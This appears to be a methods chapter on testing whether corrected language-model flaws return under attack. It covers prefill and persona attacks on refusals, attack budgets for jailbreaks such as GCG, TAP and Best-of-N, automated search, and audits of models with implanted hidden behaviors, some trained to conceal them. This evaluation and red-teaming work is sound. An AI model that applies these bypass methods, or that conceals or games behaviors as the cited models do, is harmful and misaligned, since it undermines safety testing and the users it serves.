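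Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, show this difference in a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They strengthened a persona in steps by placing up to 32 biographical facts before a question. Each fact was innocuous alone, such as a birthplace or a favorite food, but together they pointed to a particular figure. With no facts, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model never claimed to be any of the 24 harmful figures tested. With 32 facts, it did so 93% of the time, and its average alignment score fell from 100 to 11. With 20 benign figures, such as Marie Curie, it claimed the identity 97% of the time, but its alignment score was still 90.

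A low recovery rate is weak evidence that the old behavior is gone if the model rarely adopted the persona. Testers who can see only the model's replies should therefore score each reply twice, once for whether the model adopted the persona and once for whether the old behavior appeared.

### The settings of a prefill

Prefills vary in length, in how far they commit the model to the behavior, and in whether they already contain it. For the model trained to stop writing in capitals, the prefill "The answer is" does not commit it to the behavior. A sentence in ordinary type saying that the reply will be in capitals commits the model to the behavior without containing it. "THE ANSWER IS" contains the behavior, and a full paragraph in capitals contains much more of it.

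*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested prefills at two points on this scale, using harmful requests that models normally refuse. The short prefill, which was the same for every request, was a cheerful promise of detailed instructions that stopped at the start of a numbered list. The long prefill was the first 500 tokens of a full answer to the specific request, written by a model whose refusals had been removed. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that each model went on to fulfil.

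| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

A single line of text produced most of the effect. The long prefill increased it further, but it also contained a good part of the harmful answer, so the increase isn't purely due to length. To isolate length, a tester would need a third prefill of 500 tokens that contains a promise to answer but none of the answer itself.

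Whatever the setting, the judge must score only the continuation, the text the model added. Otherwise the tester's writing counts as the model's behavior. For example, Kwon and colleagues' rule for capitals has an 80% threshold. If the prefill is 100 capitalized words and the model adds 20 words in ordinary type, the whole reply is 83% capitals (treating each word as one token) and counts as a recovery, even though the model dropped the capitals at once and the continuation alone is 0% capitals. Yang and colleagues avoided this error by giving their classifier only the newly generated text.

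A judge may sometimes need to read the prefill to understand the continuation, but it should score only the continuation. Testers should also require the continuation to have a minimum length, because when a prefill stops mid-sentence, the next few words are almost forced. A model that finishes the sentence and then changes course has shown very little of the old behavior.

### Why prefills get past refusals

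Yang and colleagues traced what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B while it processes a prefill. They used a technique that translates the model's hidden states into the words those states make more likely. They built one signal from refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another from harm-related words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They scaled both signals so that 0 is the average for harmless requests and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

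The analysis covered 572 harmful requests with the short prefill, of which 383 led to a harmful answer and 189 did not. Over the course of the prefill, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 to 0.72 in the successful attacks, but only to 1.66 in the failed ones. The harm signal in the successful attacks fell less, from 1.55 to 1.30, so the model still represented the requests as harmful even though its tendency to refuse had weakened.

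Part of the difference between successful and failed attacks was already present when the prefill began, because some requests provoked a weaker refusal than others. At that point, the refusal signal was 1.57 in the attacks that would succeed and 2.16 in those that would fail, a difference more than half the size of the final gap.

Restoring the refusal signal gives stronger evidence that it matters. When Yang and colleagues pushed the signal back up during the prefill and the reply, the short prefill's success rate on the same 313 requests fell from 65.2% to 1.0% in Llama. Similar pushes in random directions reduced it only to 49.5%. In Gemma-4, however, random pushes worked almost as well as the targeted ones, so the evidence is weaker there.

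This mechanism applies to corrections that teach a model to refuse. A habit of writing in capitals involves no refusal. A prefill may bring out capitals just because text tends to continue in the style it began in, so the background rate is especially important for such behaviors.

Gautam and colleagues found another reason why a correction can fail to protect against prefill attacks. They studied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a manipulated prompt as it would to a clean one. Some versions do this by matching the model's internal states over the text that the two prompts share. A language model reads from left to right, so a prefill cannot change the states within the prompt that comes before it. Those states already match, so the training has nothing to correct. One such method left Llama-3.1-8B about as vulnerable to prefills as before, but it made Gemma-3-27B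 much more vulnerable, which this does not explain. A version that trained the model's output after the prefill worked on both models.

### The Prefill Attack Rate

A model may show a behavior without any prefill, so the rate under attack overstates what the prefill added. Gautam and colleagues corrected for this with the Prefill Attack Rate (PAR). They defined it for compliance with harmful requests, but it works for any behavior:

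PAR = P(behavior | prefill) − P(behavior)

The first term is the probability of the behavior when the reply starts with the prefill, and the second is its probability when the model writes the whole reply. Before any consistency training, PAR was 52 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 36 for Gemma-3-27B.

PAR shows how much a prefill changes one model's behavior, but a prefill can change a model that never had the flaw. To test a correction, the tester should subtract the never-trained model's PAR:

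excess PAR = PAR of the corrected model − PAR of the never-trained model

Suppose the corrected model writes in capitals on 3 of 100 questions without a prefill and on 43 with one, so its PAR is 40 points. If the never-trained model goes from 0 to 38, its PAR is 38 points and the excess is 2 points. If the never-trained model goes from 0 to 1, the excess is 39 points, and the prefill is very probably bringing back the old behavior.

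Excess PAR does not require the uncorrected model, and it has no denominator, so it avoids the instability of normalized recovery. But it doesn't measure how bad the flaw was before the correction, so it can't show how much the correction achieved.

It also doesn't measure behavior that appears without an attack. If a model already writes in capitals 90% of the time, a prefill can add at most 10 points, so a failed correction could have a lower PAR than a fairly good one. Testers should check the rates without a prefill first, and report all four rates alongside the excess.

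### Prefills that the correction did not use

Some corrections now include training against prefill attacks. *INSEP*, a method by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), mainly protects open models against people who edit the weights to remove refusals. But one part of its training places a compliant opening before a refusal, so that the model learns to refuse even after it appears to have agreed. The method draws a new opening for every prompt at every training step.

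On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score under prefill attack was 0.022 with INSEP and 0.101 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brugere and colleagues write that the method defends against prefills "by construction", since it trains on them directly. If the test uses openings like those in training, a low recovery rate may mean only that the model learned to back out of those openings. The old behavior might still return after an unfamiliar one.

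Test prefills must therefore differ from those used in the correction. Gautam and colleagues trained on 23 prefills for each harmful request in one dataset, then tested on 50 new pairs of requests and prefills built from another dataset. Their most successful method reduced PAR to 0% in both Llama and Gemma. This is better evidence than a test on the training prefills, but with only 50 pairs, the true rate could still be a few percent.

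Rewording the test prefills may not be enough if they have the same settings as the training prefills. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier method, Deep Safety Alignment, which trains models to recover after a harmful opening. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way fulfilled 0.3% of the 313 harmful requests with the short prefill and 60.1% with the 500-token prefill. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 0.3% and 6.7%. A tester who used only short prefills would have found almost no difference between the two models.

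The same precaution applies to personas, because the position of the persona text can change whether training appears to help or harm. In one experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers, then tested it with biographical facts about five notorious men. When the facts came before the question, the model's average alignment score rose from 52.6 before the training to 62.5 afterward. When the same facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0.

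The safest plan is to keep some whole settings, such as a length, a format or a position in the prompt, out of the correction and use them only for testing. Testers must run the same reserved attacks on all the control models. The correction-only model is especially useful when the correction included prefill training, because it learned the same resistance to prefills without ever having the flaw.

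### Models that notice the prefill

Some models can detect a prefill, which is text written by someone else but presented as the model's own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose independent games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn of the conversation. After the model responded, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

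Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as inserted. These detection rates are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound, because the model detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning when asked in the most effective way.

Detecting a prefill and resisting it were largely separate. When the inserted text began the reply, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but went along with it in 28% of trials. When the text was in an earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion, also in 28% of trials. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected resistance. They recommend reporting detection and resistance separately.

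Whether this undermines a test depends on what the prefill is for. If the developer is worried about users attacking the model with prefills, resistance is protection, whatever its source. But testers often use a prefill to imitate a situation the model might reach without help, such as having begun a reply badly. A model that abandons a reply because someone else wrote the opening might still have continued a bad opening of its own, in which case the measured recovery rate would be too low.

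The error may differ between the models being compared. A prefill in the flawed style resembles the uncorrected model's own writing more than the corrected model's. The corrected model may then resist more often partly because it detects more insertions, which would make the correction look more effective than it is.

Testers can reduce the problem by taking prefills from replies that the uncorrected model wrote. This should help with style, since Wang and colleagues found that a model had more trouble detecting insertions that imitated its own responses. Testers should also inspect the raw text sent to the model. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue.

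Testers should ask the model directly whether the conversation was altered, because its replies may not show that it can tell. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue an altered conversation, almost none mentioned the alteration, though several could identify it when asked. The question should come after the scored reply, so that it cannot influence that reply, and testers should also ask it about unaltered conversations to measure false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted turns in 88% of transcripts in a test involving serious misconduct. That figure is hard to interpret because there were no comparable transcripts of misconduct that the model had produced itself.

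Some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, no longer accept prefills. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older Anthropic guide for developers, recommended prefilling to control the format of replies and keep the model in character during role-play. Anthropic's current API reference still describes prefilling, but warns that a request ending in a partial reply returns an error on models that do not support it.

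Outside testers can still write a false earlier turn for such a model, because the API accepts conversations with several previous replies. This attack differs from a prefill because the model starts a new reply instead of continuing a sentence, so it can easily change course. If a tester prefilled an older model's reply but used a false earlier turn on its successor, a fall in the recovery rate could come entirely from the change of method.

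## Fixing the attack budget before the test

A tester can raise a recovery rate just by repeating the attack, without making it any stronger. Suppose a persona brings back capitals in 2% of replies, whatever the question. If the tester asks each of 100 questions once, about two will produce capitals. If the tester asks each question 50 times and counts every question that produces capitals at least once, the total rises to about 64. A recovery rate therefore depends on the attack budget as well as the model and the attack, so comparing two rates makes sense only if their budgets match.

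### How repeated attempts add up

Let p be the chance that a single attempt brings out the behavior, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that N of them all fail is (1 − p)^N, which leaves

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the example, 1 − 0.98^50 is 0.64. A behavior that appears in 1% of attempts has an even chance of appearing within 69 attempts and a 95% chance of appearing within 299.

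Attempts are independent when each one starts a new conversation and the model samples its reply afresh. The main sampling setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt gives almost the same reply every time and extra attempts add almost nothing. An attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure also breaks the assumption, because the success probability p then changes from one attempt to the next.

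The formula applies to one test item at a time, and p usually differs between items, so a tester who knows only the average single-attempt rate cannot predict the rate after repeated attempts. An average of 20% could mean that 20 questions in 100 always produce capitals and the other 80 never do, in which case the rate stays at 20% however often the tester asks. If every question has a 20% chance, ten attempts at each will produce capitals at least once on about 89 questions in 100.

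### Best of 392 against a single attempt

Most research on attack budgets concerns jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests on which the jailbreak works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B. One jailbreak only varied the sampling settings and had a success rate of 0.89. The other, GCG, uses the model's internal gradients to search for text to add to the request, and had a success rate of 0.31. The original researchers concluded that varying the settings was more effective.

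But they gave the sampling method far more attempts than GCG. For the sampling method, they generated 8 replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had an automatic scorer pick the most promising one. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps and then generated a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The 0.89 may therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to the method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would try 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search.

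They also reran the sampling method with 49 replies per request at each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests went from almost no chance of success per attempt to a slight one, which was enough to often produce a success within 49 attempts. Using different temperatures for a corrected model and its controls could create a gap between them in the same way.

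Sending a request many times can succeed without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which had allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts. They sent each request unmodified to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

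This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, and 50 replies give a judge 50 chances to produce a false positive. Many of the requests were also mild, since the earlier study reported that Llama 2 7B fulfilled 31% of them at the first attempt with no jailbreak. Even so, if a jailbreak does no better than repeating the plain request, the result is not evidence that the jailbreak's wording helps.

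The equivalent baseline for a correction is to ask the plain test question as many times as the attack is allowed to try. If capitals return on 30 questions after 50 plain repetitions, and on 32 after 50 attempts with the telegraph-operator persona, the persona has added very little. The more important finding is that the habit still appears occasionally in ordinary use.

### What to count

Attempts are only one way to measure a budget, and every unit leaves something out.

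| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Responses from the model under test | Work done elsewhere to prepare the prompts |
| Attacker-model calls | Responses from a model that writes or revises the attack | The size of that model, and any work by hand |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations in all the models involved | The risk of detection |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | The cost of each token, which is higher for larger models |
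| Human hours | Time that people spend finding the attack | Their skill, luck and knowledge of published attacks |

The tester's level of access limits what any amount of attack effort can achieve. It covers whether the tester can prefill the model's replies, write its standing instructions, or read its internal states.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue for target calls as the main unit of the attack budget. Every attack has to query the model under test, whereas only some use an attacker model or gradients. Target calls are also easy to count, even for a commercial model whose size is secret. They are scarce in practice because companies limit how fast users can send requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, make the similar point that each extra call gives the operator another chance to notice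 the attack, while computation on the attacker's own machines does not.

He, Wen and colleagues reran 11 published jailbreaks with the same limits on calls to the target model. They counted every separately generated response as a call, including refusals, blocked replies, each reply in a batch, and replies used to warm up an attack. Two of the jailbreaks show why the limit matters. TAP uses an attacker model to grow a tree of candidate prompts and prune the weak branches. Best-of-N repeatedly tries the request with random changes to its characters. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests on which each succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B.

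| Target calls allowed | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP leads by 34 requests at 5 calls, while Best-of-N leads by only 9 at 100 calls, so the second difference is less certain. But the same reversal appeared on a different set of 100 requests, averaged over five models. There TAP led by 36.4% to 27.2% at 5 calls, the two tied at 30 calls, and Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100. The broad pattern also held when He, Wen and colleagues recalculated the results for two of the models on 2,000 random resamples of the first set of requests. That check doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they ran the attacks again.

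Counting only target calls can understate the effort an attack takes. To succeed on 60% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreak ReNeLLM needed one target call per request, but it first made an average of 17.5 calls to its attacker model. Another jailbreak, PAIR, needed a limit of 13 target calls to reach the same success rate, but averaged 7.1 attacker calls. He, Wen and colleagues therefore report attacker calls separately. They acknowledge that neither count measures tokens, prices or the work of writing prompts by hand.

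Multi-turn attacks need further limits. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five jailbreaks that build up to a harmful request gradually. Fixing the number of turns, retries, calls to the target and opening strategies substantially changed the ranking of the attacks. A tester who allows "ten attempts" at such an attack should say whether an attempt means one reply or a whole conversation.

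### The case for counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that a limit on queries counts every query the same, however much computation it takes. In their version of GCG, each step runs the target model on 128 candidate prompts before generating one reply, but counts as a single query. They propose counting arithmetic operations instead, at roughly two per model parameter for every token processed, including those of the attacker model and the judge. Testers can use this total to compare very different attacks on one scale. It does not depend on the hardware, and they can convert it into energy or money.

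Their main measure is the average computation per request at the point where an attack has succeeded on half the requests. They tested ten models with 200 harmful requests, allowing at most ten queries for each. The table shows some of the results for GCG and for a jailbreak that picks from eight ready-made templates, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Model | GCG: computation to reach half | GCG: success within 10 queries | Templates: computation to reach half | Templates: success within 10 queries |
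|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Tulu 3, before post-training | 59.3 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 | 52% | 40.9 | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |

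The results on the original Tulu 3 model give the clearest support for counting computation. Both attacks succeeded on every request within ten queries, so their success rates were the same, but GCG needed more than six times as much computation as the other attack to succeed on half of the requests.

With GCG, breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smaller one. With templates, it took 2.8 times as much. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from running a bigger model, since the larger one has about 15 times as many parameters and GCG spends most of its computation running the target. This makes it harder to interpret the gap between the two attacks, which Ehghaghi and colleagues take as evidence that size protects much more against attacks that need a lot of computation than against those that need little. The fall in GCG's success rate from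 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model was harder to break.

The four Tulu 3 versions are all the same size, so this problem does not arise. Comparing them is also closer to comparing a model before and after a correction, because they are one model at successive stages of training. Measuring resistance by computation or by success rate gives mostly the same result. The model was most resistant after supervised fine-tuning, and later training made the template attack need less computation and succeed more often.

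A corrected model and its controls normally share one architecture, so a given attack uses about the same amount of computation per call on each, and counting target calls is simpler than measuring computation. Computation matters when a tester compares different attacks, or wants to know how much of it an attack would need if someone ran it on their own copy of the model. A tester who records calls and token counts for every model involved can report both measures if the models' sizes are known.

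The ten-query limit is a more serious weakness in Ehghaghi and colleagues' results. In the five-model comparison from *Fair ASR*, TAP was still ahead of Best-of-N at ten calls, so a test that stopped there would have missed Best-of-N later overtaking it.

### Tokens, hours and access

Tokens are a good unit for the budget when the model works through a long task. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how long a hacking task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. A small token budget could likewise miss a flaw that appears only late in a long task. AISI also notes that the same number of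 tokens can be used for one long attempt or several short ones, so the tester should fix that division too.

The hours experts spend finding an attack can show differences between systems that the attack's success rate does not. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of two commercial systems released six months apart. For each system, AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked across a range of requests about biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks performed similarly. Finding the jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second. But the first jailbreak was a publicly known weakness, so part of the difference comes from what other people had already published. The second jailbreak may also take only minutes to find once someone publishes it.

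The same report shows that an attacker's access can matter more than effort. The institute's experts broke models with downloadable weights much faster than well-defended closed ones, partly because anyone who has the weights can easily remove the training to refuse. A test therefore needs to give attackers the same access as the people its claim covers, whether those people can only type messages or can also write prefills.

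### Equal budgets for an attack that adapts

An adaptive attack revises its prompts based on the model's replies, so different models receive different prompts. Equal budgets therefore mean running the same search separately on each model, with the same attacker model, starting prompts, limits and stopping rule.

If the tester searches only on the corrected model and then sends the best prompts to the never-trained model, they will probably underestimate the background rate. Suppose the search finds a persona that brings out capitals on 40 questions in the corrected model and on 5 in the never-trained model. An equally long search on the never-trained model might find a different persona that brings them out on 38. The tester has to repeat the search on the never-trained model to find out whether the behavior is any easier to bring out of the corrected model, because reusing the same prompts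 only shows whether the two models respond differently to those prompts.

Prompts tuned to one model can do much worse on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to optimize strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, where the attack succeeded on 99% of requests. The same strings succeeded on only 15% of requests on the much larger Qwen3-8B. Those two models differ far more than a corrected model and its controls do, and some of the drop may have occurred because the larger model is harder to attack. The researchers did not run GCG directly on it.

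Human testers also adapt. A tester who attacks the corrected model first will reuse what worked when attacking the never-trained model. Different testers should therefore attack the models in different orders, without knowing which is which.

An equal budget sets an upper limit, and an attack that stops at its first success will use less of it on an easy model. *TRACE* (2026) measures this difference by dividing the average budget spent per item by the success rate, which gives the budget spent per success, and comparing the result with that for an undefended model. For a correction, the uncorrected model can serve as the reference. Suppose the old behavior is writing in capitals, and the attack brings it out of the uncorrected model on every question after an average of 3 calls. On the corrected model, with a limit of 100 calls per question, the attack succeeds on half the questions after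 an average of 20 calls and uses all 100 on the rest without success. That averages 60 calls per question, or 120 per success, which is 40 times as many as for the uncorrected model.

This ratio depends heavily on the limit. If the tester raised the limit to 1,000 calls and found no further recoveries, the number of calls per recovery would rise to 1,020 and the ratio to 340, even though the model had not changed. The ratio means little without the limit and the recovery rates beside it.

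### Setting the budget

The choice of budget can decide whether a correction appears to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. Under PAIR attacks, the original model was more resistant than the safety-trained version at low budgets but less resistant at higher ones. A developer who chose the budget after seeing such results could report whichever result looked better, so the tester should write down the budget before the first attack.

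The plan begins by stating the claim to be tested and the attacker it concerns. A test of the claim that ordinary users will not see the old behavior needs plain questions and normal sampling settings. The chance per conversation matters most in this test, because a flaw that appears once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 100 times in a million. A test of the claim that a determined user cannot bring the behavior back needs a large budget and an adaptive search. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying what counts as success, which requests the claim covers, and what resources and information the attacker has.

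The tester then sets a limit in one main unit, usually calls to the target model per test item, and a separate limit on any attacker model. The plan should also fix the temperature, maximum reply length, system prompt and exact model version. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that reproduces published jailbreaks, keeps each attack's original settings because a common budget might change how the attack works, and reports average tokens per query beside the success rate. This is reasonable for checking whether an attack reproduces. A tester comparing models can also keep an attack's original settings, as long as they are the same for every model.

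The plan needs two stopping rules, the first for when to stop working on an item. Stopping at the first success saves calls and doesn't change whether the item counts as recovered, but it does change the number of calls measured. Menon and Cheng subtract up to 0.2 from each success, depending on how many extra calls it took. The PAIR attack ran all 20 rounds every time, so its scores fell by exactly a fifth, the maximum penalty, on all three of their models. Stopping at the first success might have made the penalty much smaller.

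The other rule determines when the whole test ends. A tester who stops as soon as the result looks clean, or keeps going until the model fails, will bias the conclusion. The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of items in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes an alternative that uses Bayesian statistics to stop the test once the estimate is precise enough. It warns that choosing items based on earlier results can make the decision to stop unreliable, so an adaptive search should not also control when the test ends.

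Every control model gets the same attack budget, including the never-trained model, because more attempts also make it more likely to show the behavior at least once. A behavior with a 0.1% chance per attempt will appear within 392 attempts about a third of the time. If the tester gives the corrected model 392 attempts and the never-trained model one, this background rate will look like old behavior that survived the correction.

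The tester should log every attempt, with its prompt, reply, settings, score and position in the sequence, along with every attacker-model call. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems in published success rates often couldn't be corrected because the logs lacked this detail. With a full log of independent attempts, the tester can work out the success rate for any smaller budget. If 3 of 100 attempts at a question succeeded, the chance that a random 10 of them include a success is 1 − (90 × 89 × 88) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98), or 27%. For an adaptive attack, the tester must keep the attempts in order and count only the successes within the first 10. This may still understate what an attack designed for 10 attempts could do, because one designed for 100 may use its first 10 to explore.

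## Automated search for stronger attacks

Two testers with the same budget can get very different results because one has better ideas for attacks. Suppose a tester writes ten personas by hand, and the best of them brings back capitals on 6 of 100 questions. An eleventh persona might have brought them back on 60. Apart from sampling and scoring errors, the best result from a short list is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

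In a post on lapses in a model's character, Anthropic similarly points out that a fixed set of handwritten prompts misses rare failures in ordinary use because it covers far fewer queries than real users will send. Automated search uses the results of earlier prompts to choose later ones. This can raise the lower bound substantially, but the result is never an upper bound, because a better search might still find more.

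### The search loop

Nearly every automated search repeats the same cycle. A program proposes inputs, the model under test answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The program then keeps or revises the most promising inputs for the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for TAP, a jailbreak that grows a tree of prompts. In each round, an attacker model writes three variations of every prompt it has kept, and a filter drops any that have strayed from the goal. The target answers the rest, an evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. The search stops when an answer scores 10, or after ten rounds. Intermediate scores let the search distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, which it could not do with only yes-or-no judgments.

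Searches differ mainly in how they produce the next input. *Random variation* changes or resamples the input without using earlier scores and keeps whatever works best. In *refinement*, an attacker model reads the earlier prompts, answers and scores, then writes a new prompt. *Evolutionary search* keeps a population of prompts, alters or combines the best ones and discards the rest. *Reinforcement learning* changes the attacker model itself, making it more likely to write prompts like those that succeeded. Training the attacker requires many calls to the target model, but it can then write new attacks with little compute.

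A more elaborate search can be weaker than simple resampling. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) compared several methods at equal computation on Qwen3.5-4B, using 100 simulated conversations that might lead the model to encourage self-harm. A judge rated how strongly the behavior appeared, on a scale converted to percentages. Resampling, which drew several conversations per scenario and kept the worst, averaged 51%, and refinement by an attacker model averaged 66%. Two searches that optimized extra text to add to the user's message averaged 32% and 34%.

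The best method in *BLOOM-WILT* reached 100%, but it also steered the target model's word choices toward what the model would write if told to show the behavior. That is no longer an attack through the input, so the 100% is not a recovery rate. A tester who can read the model's word probabilities could still use the method to find promising conversations, then rerun them with normal sampling.

The attacker model matters as much as the search method. Morasso and colleagues ran TAP against GPT-OSS-120B with five different attacker models, keeping all other settings the same, and the success rate ranged from 41% to 94%. When they gave each attacker six personas to write as and short descriptions of known tactics, all five exceeded 97%. The average number of queries per request also rose, from 30–69 to 88–169, so a larger query budget may explain part of the gain. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker,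 however, the tactics alone accounted for 34.7 of the 39.6 percentage points gained. A report that gives only the search method therefore omits much of what determined the attack's strength.

### When every attempt fails

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) introduced a general framework in which one model, the investigator, learns to write inputs that bring out a described behavior in another model. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to train an investigator, but it works badly when the behavior is rare. If the first thousand prompts all fail, they all get the same reward, so the training has no successful prompts to reinforce.

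Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found a way around this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025). Its researchers sampled replies from a second model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior more readily. They then asked how likely the original target was to have written the same replies. This gives a lower bound on the target's tendency to show the behavior, which they call the propensity bound:

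log E_p[exp(λS)] ≥ E_q[λS + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply. The target writes y with probability p, and the proposal writes it with probability q. E_p and E_q are averages over the target's replies and the proposal's replies. S is the judge's score, which is 0 when the reply fully shows the behavior and negative when it falls short. When the weight λ is large, the left side is close to the logarithm of the probability that the target shows the behavior.

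Suppose every reply from the proposal scores 0, and the difference between the two log probabilities averages −9.2. The target then shows the behavior in at least about one in 10,000 replies, since e^−9.2 is roughly 0.0001. If a revised prompt raises the average to −6.9, the bound rises to about one in 1,000. A tester who sampled 100 replies to each prompt would probably see no successes for either one, but the investigator would receive a higher reward for the second prompt and could keep improving.

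### What search finds that lists miss

Transluce used this method on open models including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the investigators found previously unknown behaviors, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the lab's work, Schwettmann describes a case in which Qwen advised a simulated depressed user to cut a letter into their own skin. She also notes that the method finds situations that bring out a behavior but does not show how often real users are in them.

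*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to six newer open models. One method used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and another generated and tested prompts in bulk. The catalog contains more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior, each triggered by a single user message. In one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to a question asked in English about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. A tester checking whether a model stays in the user's language would be unlikely to try that question.

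Chowdhury and colleagues did not report how many of these patterns a good handwritten list would have found, and the patterns are not known to be remnants of corrected flaws. They do show that a behavior can depend on details of a prompt that have no obvious connection to it, and handwritten lists do worst in such cases.

*AuditBench* gives a more direct comparison of tools because its 56 models have known flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model without telling it which behavior they had implanted. The agent made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent identified an unknown behavior, not how often it could bring out a known one. A tester who already knows the old behavior has an easier task.

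| Tools given to the agent | Runs that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus conversations grown from 106 fixed starting instructions | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus the ability to prefill replies | about 35% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied prefills | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied texts to complete | 58.0% |

Prefilling did not help the agent until another model supplied a varied set of prefills. When the agent chose its own, it often picked openings that the model it was questioning would probably have written anyway. The fixed instructions, which came from an auditing tool called Petri, distracted the agent. In runs where it read the resulting summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise did, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. But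 Petri helped with some behaviors. The agent identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without.

One tool, which makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, is especially useful for finding contextual cues. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and the chat-only agent rarely noticed this. When these models wrote user messages, they wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. Given many of these messages, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A tester could use the same approach on a corrected model, since the messages may resemble the flawed training data.

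Automated search still misses many hidden behaviors. The hardest group of AuditBench models had learned their behavior from example conversations and had the strongest training against admitting it. On these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. One reason may be that agents settle on an idea too early. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time, and that running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

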